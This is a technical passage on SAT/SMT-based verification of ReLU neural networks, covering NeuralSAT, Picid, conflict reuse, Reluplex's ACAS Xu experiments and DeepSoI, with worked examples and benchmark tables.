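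Duong and colleagues built NeuralSAT to put the missing techniques back. It gives every neuron a Boolean variable from the start, as the plain encoding does. Its theory solver, however, also computes bounds for the whole network while most phases are still open. One of their examples has inputs x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between −2 and 2, and

h₁ = max(0, 1 − ½x₁ + ½x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
y = h₂ − h₁ − 1.

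The query is whether y can be positive. The initial bounds give only y ≤ 1, so NeuralSAT must decide a neuron's phase, and it first sets the second neuron to inactive. Then h₂ = 0 and y ≤ −1, which contradicts y > 0, so NeuralSAT learns that this neuron must be active. That requires x₁ + x₂ > 1, and the theory solver uses this constraint to derive h₁ ≥ 0.5. The first neuron must therefore also be active, so no second decision is needed. With both phases fixed, y = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 3, which is at most −0.5, so the query is UNSAT.

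Duong and colleagues' main experiment uses 60 hard queries about image classifiers. NeuralSAT solved 58 of them with restarts and 38 without. Both versions learned clauses, so the experiment measures the value of restarts in a solver that already learns. Duong and colleagues argue that restarts would do little without learned clauses, but they did not test a version without clause learning.

The comparison with other tools is also inconclusive. On ACAS Xu, NeuralSAT and the 2021 version of Marabou each solved 184 of 186 queries, but both tools can divide the input region of such small networks, which makes clause learning less important. Marabou could not run on the larger image networks. The best verifier in the comparison, α-β-CROWN, learned no clauses but solved 585 queries to NeuralSAT's 547, including all 60 hard ones. Tight bounds and fast GPU computation evidently matter a great deal,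 with or without learned clauses.

Duong and colleagues also argue that the benefit of learning grows with the size of the network. In their largest network, with 62,464 neurons, learned clauses had 16 literals on average, so a typical clause could exclude 2⁶²⁴⁴⁸ combinations of phases. But a clause of that length excludes only one in 2¹⁶, or 65,536, of the possible combinations, whatever the size of the network. It saves much work only if the search would otherwise have returned to the combinations it excludes.

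The argument for Reluplex is that most neurons never need a decision about their phase. On ACAS Xu, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs eliminated all the others, but networks with tens of thousands of neurons may behave differently. A solver can leave most phases open and still learn from conflicts between those it has fixed.

### Marabou under a full SAT solver

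Picid, the verifier whose proofs the previous section described, combines Marabou, as the theory solver, with CaDiCaL, a leading SAT solver. The two communicate through IPASIR-UP, a standard interface that lets developers replace the SAT solver without rewriting the rest.

CaDiCaL has one Boolean variable for each ReLU phase, while Marabou alone handles the weighted sums and bounds. When CaDiCaL assigns a phase, Marabou adds that phase's constraints, and when CaDiCaL backtracks, Marabou restores its earlier state. CaDiCaL can also request phases that follow from the current bounds, the reasons for them, and conflict clauses. Picid selects the next neuron to decide using a score that combines existing heuristics with VSIDS, a SAT heuristic that favours variables from recent conflicts.

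Picid derives its conflict clauses from proofs of UNSAT. For each failed case, it works backward through the proof, as the method for shrinking proofs does, to find the decisions whose bounds the proof needs. The clause negates only those decisions, whereas the simplest clause would negate every decision that led to the failed case.

The two-input example of Isac and colleagues shows how much shorter this can make a clause. Its two hidden neurons have the weighted sums x₁ᵇ = z₁ − z₂ and x₂ᵇ = −2x₁ᶠ, and its output x₂ᶠ must be at least 0.25. Suppose that the solver has made both neurons active. In Marabou's encoding, where x_aux is the first neuron's auxiliary variable, the weights in the proof give

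−2z₁ + 2z₂ − x₂ᵇ − 2x_aux = 0.

The left-hand side is at most −2. This result uses four bounds:

| Bound | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| z₁ ≥ 2 | The query |
| z₂ ≤ 1 | The query |
| x₂ᵇ ≥ 0 | The decision to make the second neuron active |
| x_aux ≥ 0 | The encoding of every ReLU |

The proof does not use the upper bound of x_aux, which the decision about the first neuron would have set. The learned clause therefore has a single literal, which makes the second neuron inactive. The second neuron's output is then 0, which contradicts the required 0.25, so the whole query is UNSAT. If the clause had been built from both decisions, the solver would still have had to examine the case where the first neuron is inactive.

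*PICID* compares its new tool, Picid, with a version of Marabou that writes proofs in the same format. Both ran on one core, with a time limit of 90 minutes for ACAS Xu and MNIST_FC and 30 minutes for the other two benchmarks. Each cell gives Marabou's figure first, then Picid's. The averages cover only queries that every tested version solved.

| Benchmark | UNSAT answers | Average time for UNSAT (s) | SAT answers | Average time for SAT (s) |
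|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 84, 98 | 647, 256 | 40, 41 | 465, 200 |
| CERSYVE | 8, 9 | 253, 90 | 10, 9 | 24.9, 5.9 |
| SAFENLP | 204, 249 | 115, 19 | 576, 626 | 0.95, 1.18 |
| MNIST_FC | 166, 212 | 336, 58 | 37, 30 | 586, 1,037 |

Picid was 2.5 to 6 times as fast on UNSAT queries, although one of its nine UNSAT answers on CERSYVE is the wrong answer mentioned earlier. Results on SAT queries were mixed, and Picid took almost twice as long as Marabou on MNIST_FC. This pattern fits clause learning, because learned clauses exclude regions without solutions, and the solver must exclude the whole search space to return UNSAT. CaDiCaL also assigns a phase to every neuron before it proposes a complete solution, whereas Reluplex can find a solution while most phases are undecided. This difference may slow Picid on larger networks, but *PICID* does not test this explanation.

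Picid's new SAT layer adds learned clauses and also changes how splits are chosen, so the speedup should be attributed to the layer as a whole. A version that divides each query among 16 cores was even faster on most benchmarks.

Picid does not yet accept disjunctions in the property, although DPLL(T) is well suited to them. Each MNIST_FC property allows nine alternatives, so the experiment required a separate query for each one.

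### Conflicts that outlive a query

Learned clauses can also save work on later queries. People often run a verifier many times on one network with slightly different conditions, for example to find the largest change to an image that leaves its classification the same. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) keep the conflicts from each run of Marabou and load them into CaDiCaL for the next run.

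Reusing a conflict from an earlier query is safe if the new query allows only inputs and outputs that the earlier one also allowed. In the |x| network with x between 0 and 0.4 and y at least 0.5, the first neuron can't be active while the second is inactive. This remains true if the upper limit on x falls to 0.3. If the limit rises to 0.6, the same combination of phases allows the solution x = 0.5, so reusing the conflict could produce a wrong UNSAT answer. When Elsaleh and colleagues search for the largest safe change to an image, they therefore reuse conflicts only from queries that allowed larger changes.

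On 1,000 images of handwritten digits, reusing conflicts cut the average time per image from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds and raised the number of images solved within the time limit from 160 to 185. The gain was larger in a method that divides the input region whenever a query takes too long, because the search of each part can reuse every conflict found in the whole region. With this method, the average time over 491 queries fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds.

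The stored conflicts rarely took effect, 8.2 times per image in the first test and 1.7 times per query in the second, but each use can remove a large part of the search. Elsaleh and colleagues build their clauses from the full list of decisions, so shorter clauses like Picid's might apply more often.

### Reluplex as branch and bound

Bunel and colleagues proposed reading Reluplex as branch and bound, an interpretation that requires neither a SAT engine nor a theory solver. Elsaleh and colleagues also classify Reluplex and Marabou as branch-and-bound verifiers.

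Reluplex can be viewed as a branch-and-bound verifier because it reaches UNSAT by building the same kind of tree of splits as other verifiers of that type. Two improvements from branch and bound, tighter bounds and better choices of where to split, can therefore help Reluplex too.

The DPLL(T) view explains SAT answers that need no split less well. The run on the |x| network never branches, so its tree has only one node, and all eight pivots and updates happen in that node. In this view, repair searches for a solution within a subproblem and affects the tree only through the repair count that determines where to branch.

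Reluplex checks only whether each subproblem's relaxation has a solution. Branch-and-bound methods for optimisation also compute a number for each subproblem, such as a lower bound on the output. If they run out of time, they can still report how close they came to proving the property, whereas Reluplex has no bound on the output to report.

Finally, basic branch and bound doesn't record why a subproblem failed, so it has no information to guide a backjump or form a learned clause. Elsaleh and colleagues add such a record to a branch-and-bound loop and say that their method works with any branch-and-bound verifier. The result is close to DPLL(T), except that the verifier controls the search and calls the SAT solver at each node, whereas in Picid the SAT solver controls the search and calls the verifier.

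## What the experiments show about lazy repair

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks built for ACAS Xu. Their results are good evidence that a solver can leave most ReLUs undecided on a network of realistic size. The results show much less about repair itself, because every run also tightened bounds.

The networks have less than 3 MB of weights. They replace a lookup table of more than 2 GB, a size that raised concerns about certified avionics hardware. There is one network for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 5 inputs and 300 ReLUs. Earlier certification work relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no finite number of simulations can test every input in a continuous range.

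### Eight satisfiable queries

The first experiment compared Reluplex with four SMT solvers and with Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and integer programs. Katz and colleagues arbitrarily picked two of the networks and posed eight queries, each asking whether a certain output can be at least some constant c. All eight are satisfiable. The table gives solution times in seconds, and a dash means the solver gave no answer within four hours.

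| Solver | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Z3 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Yices | 1 | 37 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| MathSat | 2,040 | 9,780 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Gurobi | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 93 | 4 | 7 | 9 |

Only Reluplex answered all eight queries, although Gurobi was faster on the three it could solve. According to its logs, Gurobi finished quickly when it could avoid case splits and timed out when it needed them. Katz and colleagues don't report how many splits Reluplex made on these queries. On the other five, repair may have made splits unnecessary, or Reluplex may have handled its splits better than Gurobi did.

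Reluplex is well suited to satisfiable queries because repair is a search for satisfying values, and every query here had some. The difficulty of the search depends on the threshold c. If many inputs push the output above c, trying inputs at random would also work, but the paper doesn't include random search as a baseline.

The solvers differed in other ways too. The SMT solvers used exact arithmetic and received each ReLU as an if-then-else expression, while Reluplex used floating-point numbers. Gurobi also uses floating-point numbers, which makes it the more informative comparison, but it received a weak encoding. For each ReLU, Katz and colleagues gave it two Boolean variables, b_on and b_off, and a very large constant M:

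b_on + b_off = 1
xᶠ ≥ 0
xᵇ − M·b_off ≤ xᶠ ≤ xᵇ + M·b_off
xᶠ ≤ M·b_on
xᵇ ≤ M·b_on

If b_on is 1, the third line makes xᶠ equal to xᵇ. If b_off is 1, the last two lines make the neuron inactive. An integer programming solver first lets such variables take fractional values, and with both at ½ and xᵇ at 0, xᶠ can be anything up to M/2. The relaxation therefore hardly connects the two members of the pair. An encoding that uses the actual bounds l and u of xᵇ in place of M is much tighter, and its relaxation implies

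xᶠ ≤ u(xᵇ − l)/(u − l).

With l = −1 and u = 1, this limits xᶠ to at most ½ when xᵇ is 0. Bunel and colleagues tried several such encodings on ACAS Xu queries and found that Gurobi was much slower with the loosest bounds. Some of Gurobi's failures in 2017 may therefore be due to the value of M.

### Ten properties

The main experiment checked ten properties that the networks ought to have. As before, UNSAT means that the property holds.

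| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Distant and much slower intruder: the score of "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score |
| 3 | Intruder directly ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" |
| 4 | Intruder directly ahead, moving away at a lower speed: never "clear of conflict" |
| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" |
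| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" |
| 9 | Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" |
| 10 | Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" |

In the results, depth is the largest number of nested splits, averaged over the networks in the row. Times and splits are totals.

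| Property | Networks | Result | Time (s) | Depth | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | UNSAT | 394,517 | 47 | 1,522,384 |
| 1 | 4 | time-out | | | |
| 2 | 1 | UNSAT | 463 | 55 | 88,388 |
| 2 | 35 | SAT | 82,419 | 44 | 284,515 |
| 3 | 42 | UNSAT | 28,156 | 22 | 52,080 |
| 4 | 42 | UNSAT | 12,475 | 21 | 23,940 |
| 5 | 1 | UNSAT | 19,355 | 46 | 58,914 |
| 6 | 1 | UNSAT | 180,288 | 50 | 548,496 |
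| 7 | 1 | time-out | | | |
| 8 | 1 | SAT | 40,102 | 69 | 116,697 |
| 9 | 1 | UNSAT | 99,634 | 48 | 227,002 |
| 10 | 1 | UNSAT | 19,944 | 49 | 88,520 |

Reluplex settled 166 of 171 cases, counting each pairing of a property with a network as one case, with about three million splits and ten days of computing. The row for the single UNSAT case of property 2 looks odd because it works out at 5 milliseconds per split, whereas every other row lies between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. The paper does not comment on this, and it may be a misprint.

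The 35 counterexamples to property 2 were acceptable behaviour, because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advisory. The counterexample to property 8 showed a real disagreement between the network and the lookup table. Simulations had already revealed it, and the plan was to retrain the network.

The ten properties have since become a standard benchmark. VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for neural network verifiers, turns them into 186 queries, and *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) limits each to 116 seconds. In the results of *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the fastest tools answered many of these queries in one to three seconds, and other tools typically took 6 to 60. The queries are still hard for solvers that write detailed proofs or compute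 exactly. *PICID* reports that Picid on 16 cores solved 154 of 180 within 90 minutes each, and that cvc5, the successor to CVC4, solved none in two hours.

### What kept the trees small

Katz and colleagues point out that the depths are far below 300, so Reluplex never split on most of the ReLUs, and that the split counts imply heavy pruning. A full tree of depth 21 has about 2.1 million splits, but the runs for property 4 averaged 570. The runs for property 1 averaged about 37,000 splits at a depth of 47, where a full tree would have about 10¹⁴.

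Repair may not explain this result, since 130 of the 166 answers were UNSAT and a repair cannot close a branch. It can help an UNSAT run only by influencing where the solver splits or through its pivots, which produce new rows from which the solver may derive better bounds.

The shallow search trees are better evidence for lazy splitting than for repair. A solver with a splitting threshold of zero would also avoid splitting on ReLUs that never break, and it might not need deeper trees than Reluplex. The tables list the number of splits but not repairs, so they don't show how many repairs succeeded.

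Katz and colleagues themselves give much of the credit to the bounds. Their remark that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often eliminated all the others comes in a passage about how useful bound tightening was. Ten per cent of an ACAS Xu network is 30 ReLUs. Properties 3 and 4 stayed below that, at about 7%, while most of the other rows reached 15% to 18% and property 8 reached 23%. (These are the deepest branches, so a typical branch may have been closer to the 10%.)

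The 36 SAT cases took many splits on average, about 8,100 each for the satisfiable cases of property 2 and 116,697 for property 8. Finding a counterexample after few splits or none would have shown most directly that repair is useful. Repair may still have found the counterexample in the last branch, where the solver had fixed only some of the phases, but it had evidently failed many times before then.

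It would have helped a great deal if the paper had also reported two more runs of the same program, one that split without any repairs and one that repaired without tightening bounds.

### Changing only the size of the region

A smaller experiment in the 2017 paper is closer to a controlled test, although it varies the query rather than the algorithm. Katz and colleagues took five inputs to one network and checked whether the recommended advisory stays the same when each coordinate changes by at most δ. Two of the five inputs illustrate the results, with times in seconds.

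| δ | First input | Fifth input |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | SAT, 135 | UNSAT, 14,560 |
| 0.075 | SAT, 239 | UNSAT, 4,344 |
| 0.05 | SAT, 24 | UNSAT, 1,331 |
| 0.025 | UNSAT, 609 | UNSAT, 221 |
| 0.01 | UNSAT, 57 | UNSAT, 6 |

For the fifth input, a region one-tenth as wide took about 1/2,400 of the time, with the same network and repair rules. A narrower region gives every neuron narrower bounds, so more ReLU phases are fixed before the search begins. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a narrower region also keeps the other advisories further from being selected, and Bunel and colleagues found that a large margin makes queries easier for almost any method.

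For the first input, Reluplex found a counterexample in 24 seconds at δ = 0.05. That counterexample also lies within the two larger regions, but the solver took 135 and 239 seconds on those, so having more solutions did not make the search faster. This is only one input, but it suggests that the time to reach a SAT answer depends heavily on which repairs and splits the solver tries first.

Property 7, the only one of the ten with no answer, allows almost every position, heading and speed. Properties with narrower ranges can also take a long time to check. Property 9 restricts both angles and both speeds to small ranges, and it still took nearly 28 hours.

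### An independent comparison

Bunel and colleagues ran the published Reluplex program against other methods, with two hours and one processor core per query. They used three sets of queries:

- CollisionDetection has 500 queries about a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide.
- ACAS has 188 queries about the ACAS Xu networks.
- PCAMNIST has 27 queries about networks that classify handwritten digits as odd or even. Its networks vary in width, depth and number of inputs.

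CollisionDetection hardly separated the methods, since most finished every query within about 10 seconds. PCAMNIST was too hard, and no method solved more than half of it. ACAS therefore gives the clearest comparison. Reluplex solved 79.26% of its queries (149 of 188) in two hours, the best result among the existing methods. BaBSB, a new branch-and-bound method, solved 98.40% (185) within one hour and reached 79% about a hundred times faster than Reluplex.

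The methods spent their time very differently. On 20 of the ACAS queries, Bunel and colleagues measured the average time per subproblem:

| Method | How it splits | Seconds per subproblem |
|---|---|---|
| Planet | on ReLUs | 0.0015 |
| MIPplanet (Gurobi with tight bounds) | on integer variables | 0.017 |
| Reluplex | on ReLUs that repairs fail to fix | 0.30 |
| reluBaB | on the first undecided ReLU | 1.69 |
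| BaBSB | on the input with the best estimated gain | 1.81 |
| BaB | on the input with the widest range | 2.11 |

The three branch-and-bound methods recompute the bounds of the whole network for each subproblem, so they take the longest per subproblem but need far fewer of them. The comparison is not quite even. According to the 2020 version, Reluplex and Planet solve their linear programs with GLPK, while the other methods use Gurobi, which may be faster. Reluplex also did not support taking the maximum of several values, so Bunel and colleagues had to rewrite each maximum with extra ReLUs.

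Planet is the closest thing to Reluplex without repair. Like Reluplex, it splits on ReLUs, analyses conflicts and uses GLPK, but it returns SAT only after assigning a phase to every ReLU. It solved none of the satisfiable ACAS queries. Reluplex had found counterexamples to 36 of the original ACAS Xu cases, and in this comparison it solved more ACAS queries overall than Planet. I would count this as the best evidence for repair if not for the bounds.

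Planet computes one relaxation for the whole input region and uses it throughout the search, whereas Reluplex keeps tightening bounds as it searches. reluBaB uses the same relaxation and the same kind of splits as Planet but rebuilds the relaxation after every split, and it did far better than Planet without repairing anything. So Reluplex's lead over Planet could come from repair, from tightening bounds during the search, or from both.

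A tight relaxation can also make repair unnecessary. Planet's relaxation includes the inequality given above for Gurobi, which for a neuron with xᵇ between −1 and 1 is xᶠ ≤ ½ + ½xᵇ. The one-neuron query that made the repair rules loop requires xᶠ = 1 + ½xᵇ. These constraints contradict each other, so the query is unsatisfiable, and showing this takes no repair or split.

The 2020 version adds larger networks and worse results for Reluplex. On digit classifiers with convolutional layers, Bunel and colleagues first tested only queries that MIPplanet could solve within 100 seconds. Reluplex, Planet and reluBaB timed out on every one. On TwinStream, a set of 81 artificial queries that are all UNSAT, Reluplex wrongly returned SAT several times, and Bunel and colleagues counted those queries as unsolved.

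Satisfiable queries also allow a much simpler alternative to repair. The branch-and-bound methods look for counterexamples by picking random inputs from the current subproblem and running them through the network. Each candidate automatically satisfies all the ReLUs and can fail only the output condition, so it needs no repair. Bunel and colleagues found their methods extremely efficient on the satisfiable ACAS queries, although a few remained unsolved.

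## Later ways of choosing and replacing repairs

The Reluplex rules let a solver change either member of a broken pair, repair the broken pairs in any order, and try either phase first after a split. Marabou's developers first looked for good ways to make these choices and later replaced repairs with a different kind of search. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) already treats repair as an optional addition. It describes Reluplex as a depth-first search over phases and notes that the original program tries a "greedy fix" before it splits.

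### Choosing by polarity

In their 2020 paper on parallel solving, Wu and colleagues use one number both to choose repairs and to order phases. If xᵇ lies between l and u, with l below 0 and u above it, the neuron's polarity is

p = (u + l)/(u − l).

Polarity is 0 when the range is symmetric around 0. It approaches 1 when almost the whole range is positive and −1 when almost all of it is negative.

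The paper's example is a neuron with −2 ≤ xᵇ ≤ 1 whose current values are xᵇ = −1 and xᶠ = 1. Update_f would set xᶠ to 0 and make the neuron inactive, while Update_b would set xᵇ to 1 and make it active. The polarity is −1/3, which means the inactive phase covers more of the range, so the heuristic selects Update_f. After a split, the solver also tries the phase with the wider range first, assuming that it is more likely to contain a solution. This is a rough guess, because polarity doesn't account for which values of xᵇ would satisfy the rest of the query.

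Polarity can guide a repair only if the two updates put the neuron in different phases. For example, when xᵇ is 3 and xᶠ is 1, both updates leave the neuron active.

The one-neuron query with xᵇ between −1 and 3 shows another limit of choosing repairs by polarity. Its polarity is 0.5, which favours the active phase and therefore Update_b. The solution xᵇ = xᶠ = 2 is in the active phase, but each Update_b repair only halves the gap. Polarity helps once the solver splits, because the solver then tries the active case first and simplex finds the solution there.

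Wu and colleagues prefer to split on ReLUs whose polarity is close to 0. A neuron with −9 ≤ xᵇ ≤ 1 has a polarity of −0.8, and splitting on it leaves an inactive case almost as hard as the original problem. They choose among the first 5% of the undecided ReLUs, counting from the input, because bounds in early layers affect more of the network. They use this rule to divide a query among processors. Dividing queries this way solved 554 of 680, while dividing the input ranges solved 416. On ACAS Xu, which has only five inputs, dividing the input ranges solved slightly more queries, 175 against 170. These figures compare ReLU splits with input splits, so they do not show whether polarity is better than other rules for choosing a ReLU.

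Neurons with lopsided ranges make poor splits, so Wu and colleagues try to fix their phases before the search. The solver temporarily assumes the phase with the smaller range and works on the query for up to two seconds. If it finds a contradiction, the neuron must be in the other phase. The solver repeats this for all undecided neurons until a full pass fixes no more phases.

The next table shows what the two techniques added. The tests used input splits for ACAS Xu and ReLU splits for the other networks. "Direction heuristic" means that the solver used polarity to choose both the repairs and the order of the phases.

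| Version | SAT answers | UNSAT answers | Total of 680 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither technique | 101 | 458 | 559 |
| Direction heuristic | 105 | 461 | 566 |
| Fixing phases beforehand | 99 | 463 | 562 |
| Both | 109 | 465 | 574 |

The direction heuristic alone solved seven more queries, about 1%. Because the experiment changed both the choice of repair and the order of phases, its results don't show which change helped. The order of phases should matter little for UNSAT queries, because both phases of every split have to fail. Wu and colleagues suggest that the three extra UNSAT answers came from the repairs, since a different choice of repair changes which ReLU reaches the splitting threshold first. That is plausible, but a difference of three queries under a one-hour limit could also be due to chance.

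Six of the seven extra answers were for digit classifiers, where Marabou's splitting threshold was 20. On ACAS Xu the threshold was 1, so the choice of repair could make little difference. On the third group of networks, which locate an aircraft on a taxiway, the threshold was also 20, but the heuristic brought no improvement.

Wu and colleagues do not say how Marabou chose between xᵇ and xᶠ without the heuristic, and they give no rule for which broken pair to repair first. The method that replaced repair in Marabou does not need such a rule, because it takes all broken pairs into account at once.

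### One cost for all the ReLUs

*Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (Wu, Zeljić and colleagues, 2022) introduces DeepSoI, a method named after the "sum of infeasibilities". In linear programming, this sum measures how far an assignment's variables are outside their bounds. DeepSoI applies the same idea to violated ReLUs.

They start from the relaxation that Planet uses, which is tighter than the one in Reluplex. For each undecided neuron with l ≤ xᵇ ≤ u, it has three inequalities:

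xᶠ ≥ 0
xᶠ ≥ xᵇ
xᶠ ≤ u(xᵇ − l)/(u − l)

These inequalities confine the pair to a triangle whose two lower sides are the graph of the ReLU. The error of a neuron is its height above that graph:

error = min(xᶠ − xᵇ, xᶠ).

The first term is the error if the neuron is active, and the second is the error if it is inactive. The total error of an assignment is the sum of the errors of all neurons. No error is negative inside the triangles, so the total is 0 exactly when every ReLU holds. Without the relaxation, a pair with xᵇ = 2 and xᶠ = 1 would have an error of −1, which could cancel a positive error elsewhere.

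Simplex can't minimise this cost directly, because a minimum of two terms is not linear. DeepSoI therefore chooses one of the two terms for each neuron, in effect guessing its phase. The sum of the chosen terms is linear, so simplex can minimise it over the relaxation. In Marabou's encoding, xᶠ − xᵇ is the auxiliary variable x_aux, so the objective is the sum of x_aux over the neurons guessed active and xᶠ over the neurons guessed inactive.

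If the minimum is 0, every term is 0, so all the ReLUs hold and the answer is SAT. If the minimum is positive, no solution has this combination of phases, because such a solution would make every chosen term 0. This rules out only one of up to 2ⁿ combinations.

Unlike a case split, a guess changes only the objective. The bounds and equations still allow both phases of every neuron, and the solver can change a guess without backtracking.

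The |x| network has two neurons, so it has four possible objectives. Suppose −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and 0.5 ≤ y ≤ 1. Since x₁ᵇ = x, x₂ᵇ = −x and y = x₁ᶠ + x₂ᶠ, the objectives simplify as follows.

| First neuron | Second neuron | Objective | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | y − x | 0 |
| Inactive | Active | y + x | 0 |
| Active | Active | y | 0.5 |
| Inactive | Inactive | y | 0.5 |

The two combinations with a minimum of 0 are the ones that contain solutions, such as x = 0.5 and x = −0.5.

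### How the search moves, and when it splits

DeepSoI first uses simplex to find an assignment that satisfies the relaxation. If none exists, the current case is UNSAT. If the assignment already satisfies all the ReLU constraints, the query is SAT. Otherwise, the signs of the xᵇ values determine the first guess, and simplex minimises the corresponding objective.

If the minimum c is positive, DeepSoI picks a ReLU at random, flips its guessed phase and minimises again. It accepts the new guess, whose minimum is c′, with probability

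min(1, e^(−β(c′ − c))).

The search always accepts a change that lowers the cost. Wu and colleagues set β to 10, so it also accepts an increase of 0.1 about 37% of the time and an increase of 0.5 less than 1% of the time. Accepting some increases lets the search leave a combination of phases where flipping any one phase would raise the cost.

In the |x| query, simplex might start from x = 0 with x₁ᶠ = y = 0.5. Both weighted sums are 0, so both neurons count as active and the first minimum is 0.5. Flipping either neuron to inactive then reduces the minimum to 0, and the solver returns SAT.

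The one-neuron query with xᵇ between −1 and 3 does not even need a flip. The query requires xᶠ = 1 + ½xᵇ, and the last inequality of the relaxation becomes xᶠ ≤ ¾xᵇ + ¾. Together they give xᵇ ≥ 1, while xᶠ ≥ xᵇ gives xᵇ ≤ 2. Every assignment that simplex can find therefore has a positive xᵇ, and the first guess is that the neuron is active. The objective is

xᶠ − xᵇ = 1 − ½xᵇ,

which reaches its minimum of 0 at xᵇ = 2. One optimisation thus finds the solution that Update_b approaches forever. It can do so because the relaxation adds the inequality xᶠ ≥ xᵇ, whose boundary passes through the solution, and the objective moves the assignment to that boundary.

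(If the search had started with the inactive guess, it would have minimised xᶠ and obtained 1.5 at xᵇ = 1. The only possible flip would then have led to the solution.)

Most queries are harder, so the search needs a limit. DeepSoI stops after a fixed number of rejected flips (two in the main experiments), and the solver then splits. This limit corresponds to Reluplex's splitting threshold, but it applies to the whole search between two splits, while Reluplex keeps a separate count for each pair.

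The flips also help to decide where to split. For each ReLU, the solver keeps a score called its pseudo-impact. Whenever the search tries to flip that ReLU, the solver updates the score to

½ · (old score) + ½ · |c′ − c|.

It splits on the ReLU with the highest score. Near the top of the search tree, it uses a fixed rule because there have been too few flips for reliable scores. Reluplex's repair count records only how often a pair needed fixing, whereas pseudo-impact estimates how much the neuron's phase affects the errors in the whole network.

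### Repair and cost minimisation compared

During the search, Reluplex alternates between violated ReLU constraints and violated bounds, while DeepSoI always satisfies the relaxation and allows only ReLU constraints to be violated. The function DeepSoI minimizes also measures progress across the whole network, which Reluplex's repair rules do not.

Wu and colleagues criticise Reluplex for this alternation between repairs and simplex, which only a split can end. DeepSoI, in contrast, would eventually try every combination of phases with probability 1 if it ran without a limit, so it would find any solution that exists, but they have no bound on how long this would take. With a limit of two rejections, the solver usually has to split long before it could try every combination.

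DeepSoI runs an optimisation for every flip, whereas a Reluplex repair needs one update and sometimes a pivot before simplex restores the bounds. Each flip changes one term of the objective but none of the constraints, so simplex can continue from the previous assignment.

PeregriNN, an earlier verifier, also gives the linear solver an objective to reduce ReLU violations. This objective only approximates the violations, and an assignment that minimises it may not be a real counterexample. On 270 queries about digit classifiers, PeregriNN solved 121 and DeepSoI solved 136.

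### What the experiments found

The main experiments used 990 queries about 11 image networks, which had 512 to 5,196 ReLUs each, compared with 300 in an ACAS Xu network. Each query ran on one processor core with a one-hour limit.

| Method | Choice of split | Queries solved |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex in Marabou | not stated | 263 |
| Relaxation only | estimated number of tightened bounds | 463 |
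| Gurobi with an exact integer encoding | Gurobi's own | 673 |
| DeepSoI | estimated number of tightened bounds | 711 |
| DeepSoI with a greedier search | pseudo-impact | 721 |
| DeepSoI | pseudo-impact | 730 |

(Some of the published totals differ by one or two from the sums of the results for each network.)

The clearest comparison is between the relaxation alone and the version of DeepSoI with the same splitting rule. Both start from the same bounds, so the 248 additional queries that DeepSoI solved are good evidence that minimising the cost helps. Pseudo-impact added another 19. The greedier search always moves to a lower-cost neighbouring guess if there is one and otherwise moves at random. It did almost as well, so the exact rule for accepting flips seems to matter much less than the cost itself.

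Reluplex solved 200 fewer queries than the relaxation alone, which repairs nothing. It solved none of the queries about three of the larger networks, where DeepSoI solved 71, 87 and 42 of 90. On one network that recognises traffic signs, Reluplex and the relaxation alone both solved all 90 queries, but Reluplex took 62,590 seconds in total and the relaxation took 2,435. But on one of the CIFAR10 networks, which classify small colour images, Reluplex solved 33 queries and the relaxation alone solved 26.

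The comparison is not controlled, so it cannot show whether repairs do more harm than good. The relaxation-only version used Gurobi, a fast commercial solver, and the appendix with the Reluplex results does not list the linear solver or splitting rule used in those runs. A fair test would use the same solver, bounds and splits with and without repairs.

A smaller experiment varied the number of rejected flips that DeepSoI allows before a split. It used 360 queries, Marabou's own simplex engine and a fixed order of splits. The last two rows cover only UNSAT queries that every version solved.

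| Rejected flips allowed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT queries solved | 192 | 199 | 196 | 204 | 203 | 207 |
| UNSAT queries solved | 91 | 90 | 90 | 89 | 90 | 89 |
| Average time (s) | 97.8 | 129.0 | 83.6 | 108.1 | 137.0 | 187.8 |
| Average search states | 12,948 | 12,712 | 6,122 | 5,586 | 6,404 | 8,948 |

More searching found more solutions. Allowing three rejections instead of one also halved the number of search states on UNSAT queries, which is more surprising because those queries have no solution to find. The order of splits was fixed, so better choices of where to split can't explain the reduction. Wu and colleagues attribute it to bounds that simplex derives while minimising the cost function and that the solver keeps afterwards. Reluplex's repairs also involve pivots that can produce new bounds, so they might help UNSAT queries in the same way, but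 no published experiment has measured this.

Searching longer doesn't always help, since allowing six rejections took almost twice as long as allowing one. A comparison with ERAN, a verifier that relies on abstract interpretation (computing ranges guaranteed to contain every neuron's value), shows a similar pattern. ERAN solved 663 of the 990 queries in its better configuration. It solved more than DeepSoI when the time limit was under 30 seconds and fewer when it was longer. Wu and colleagues suggest that on easy queries, splitting early may be better than searching each case thoroughly.

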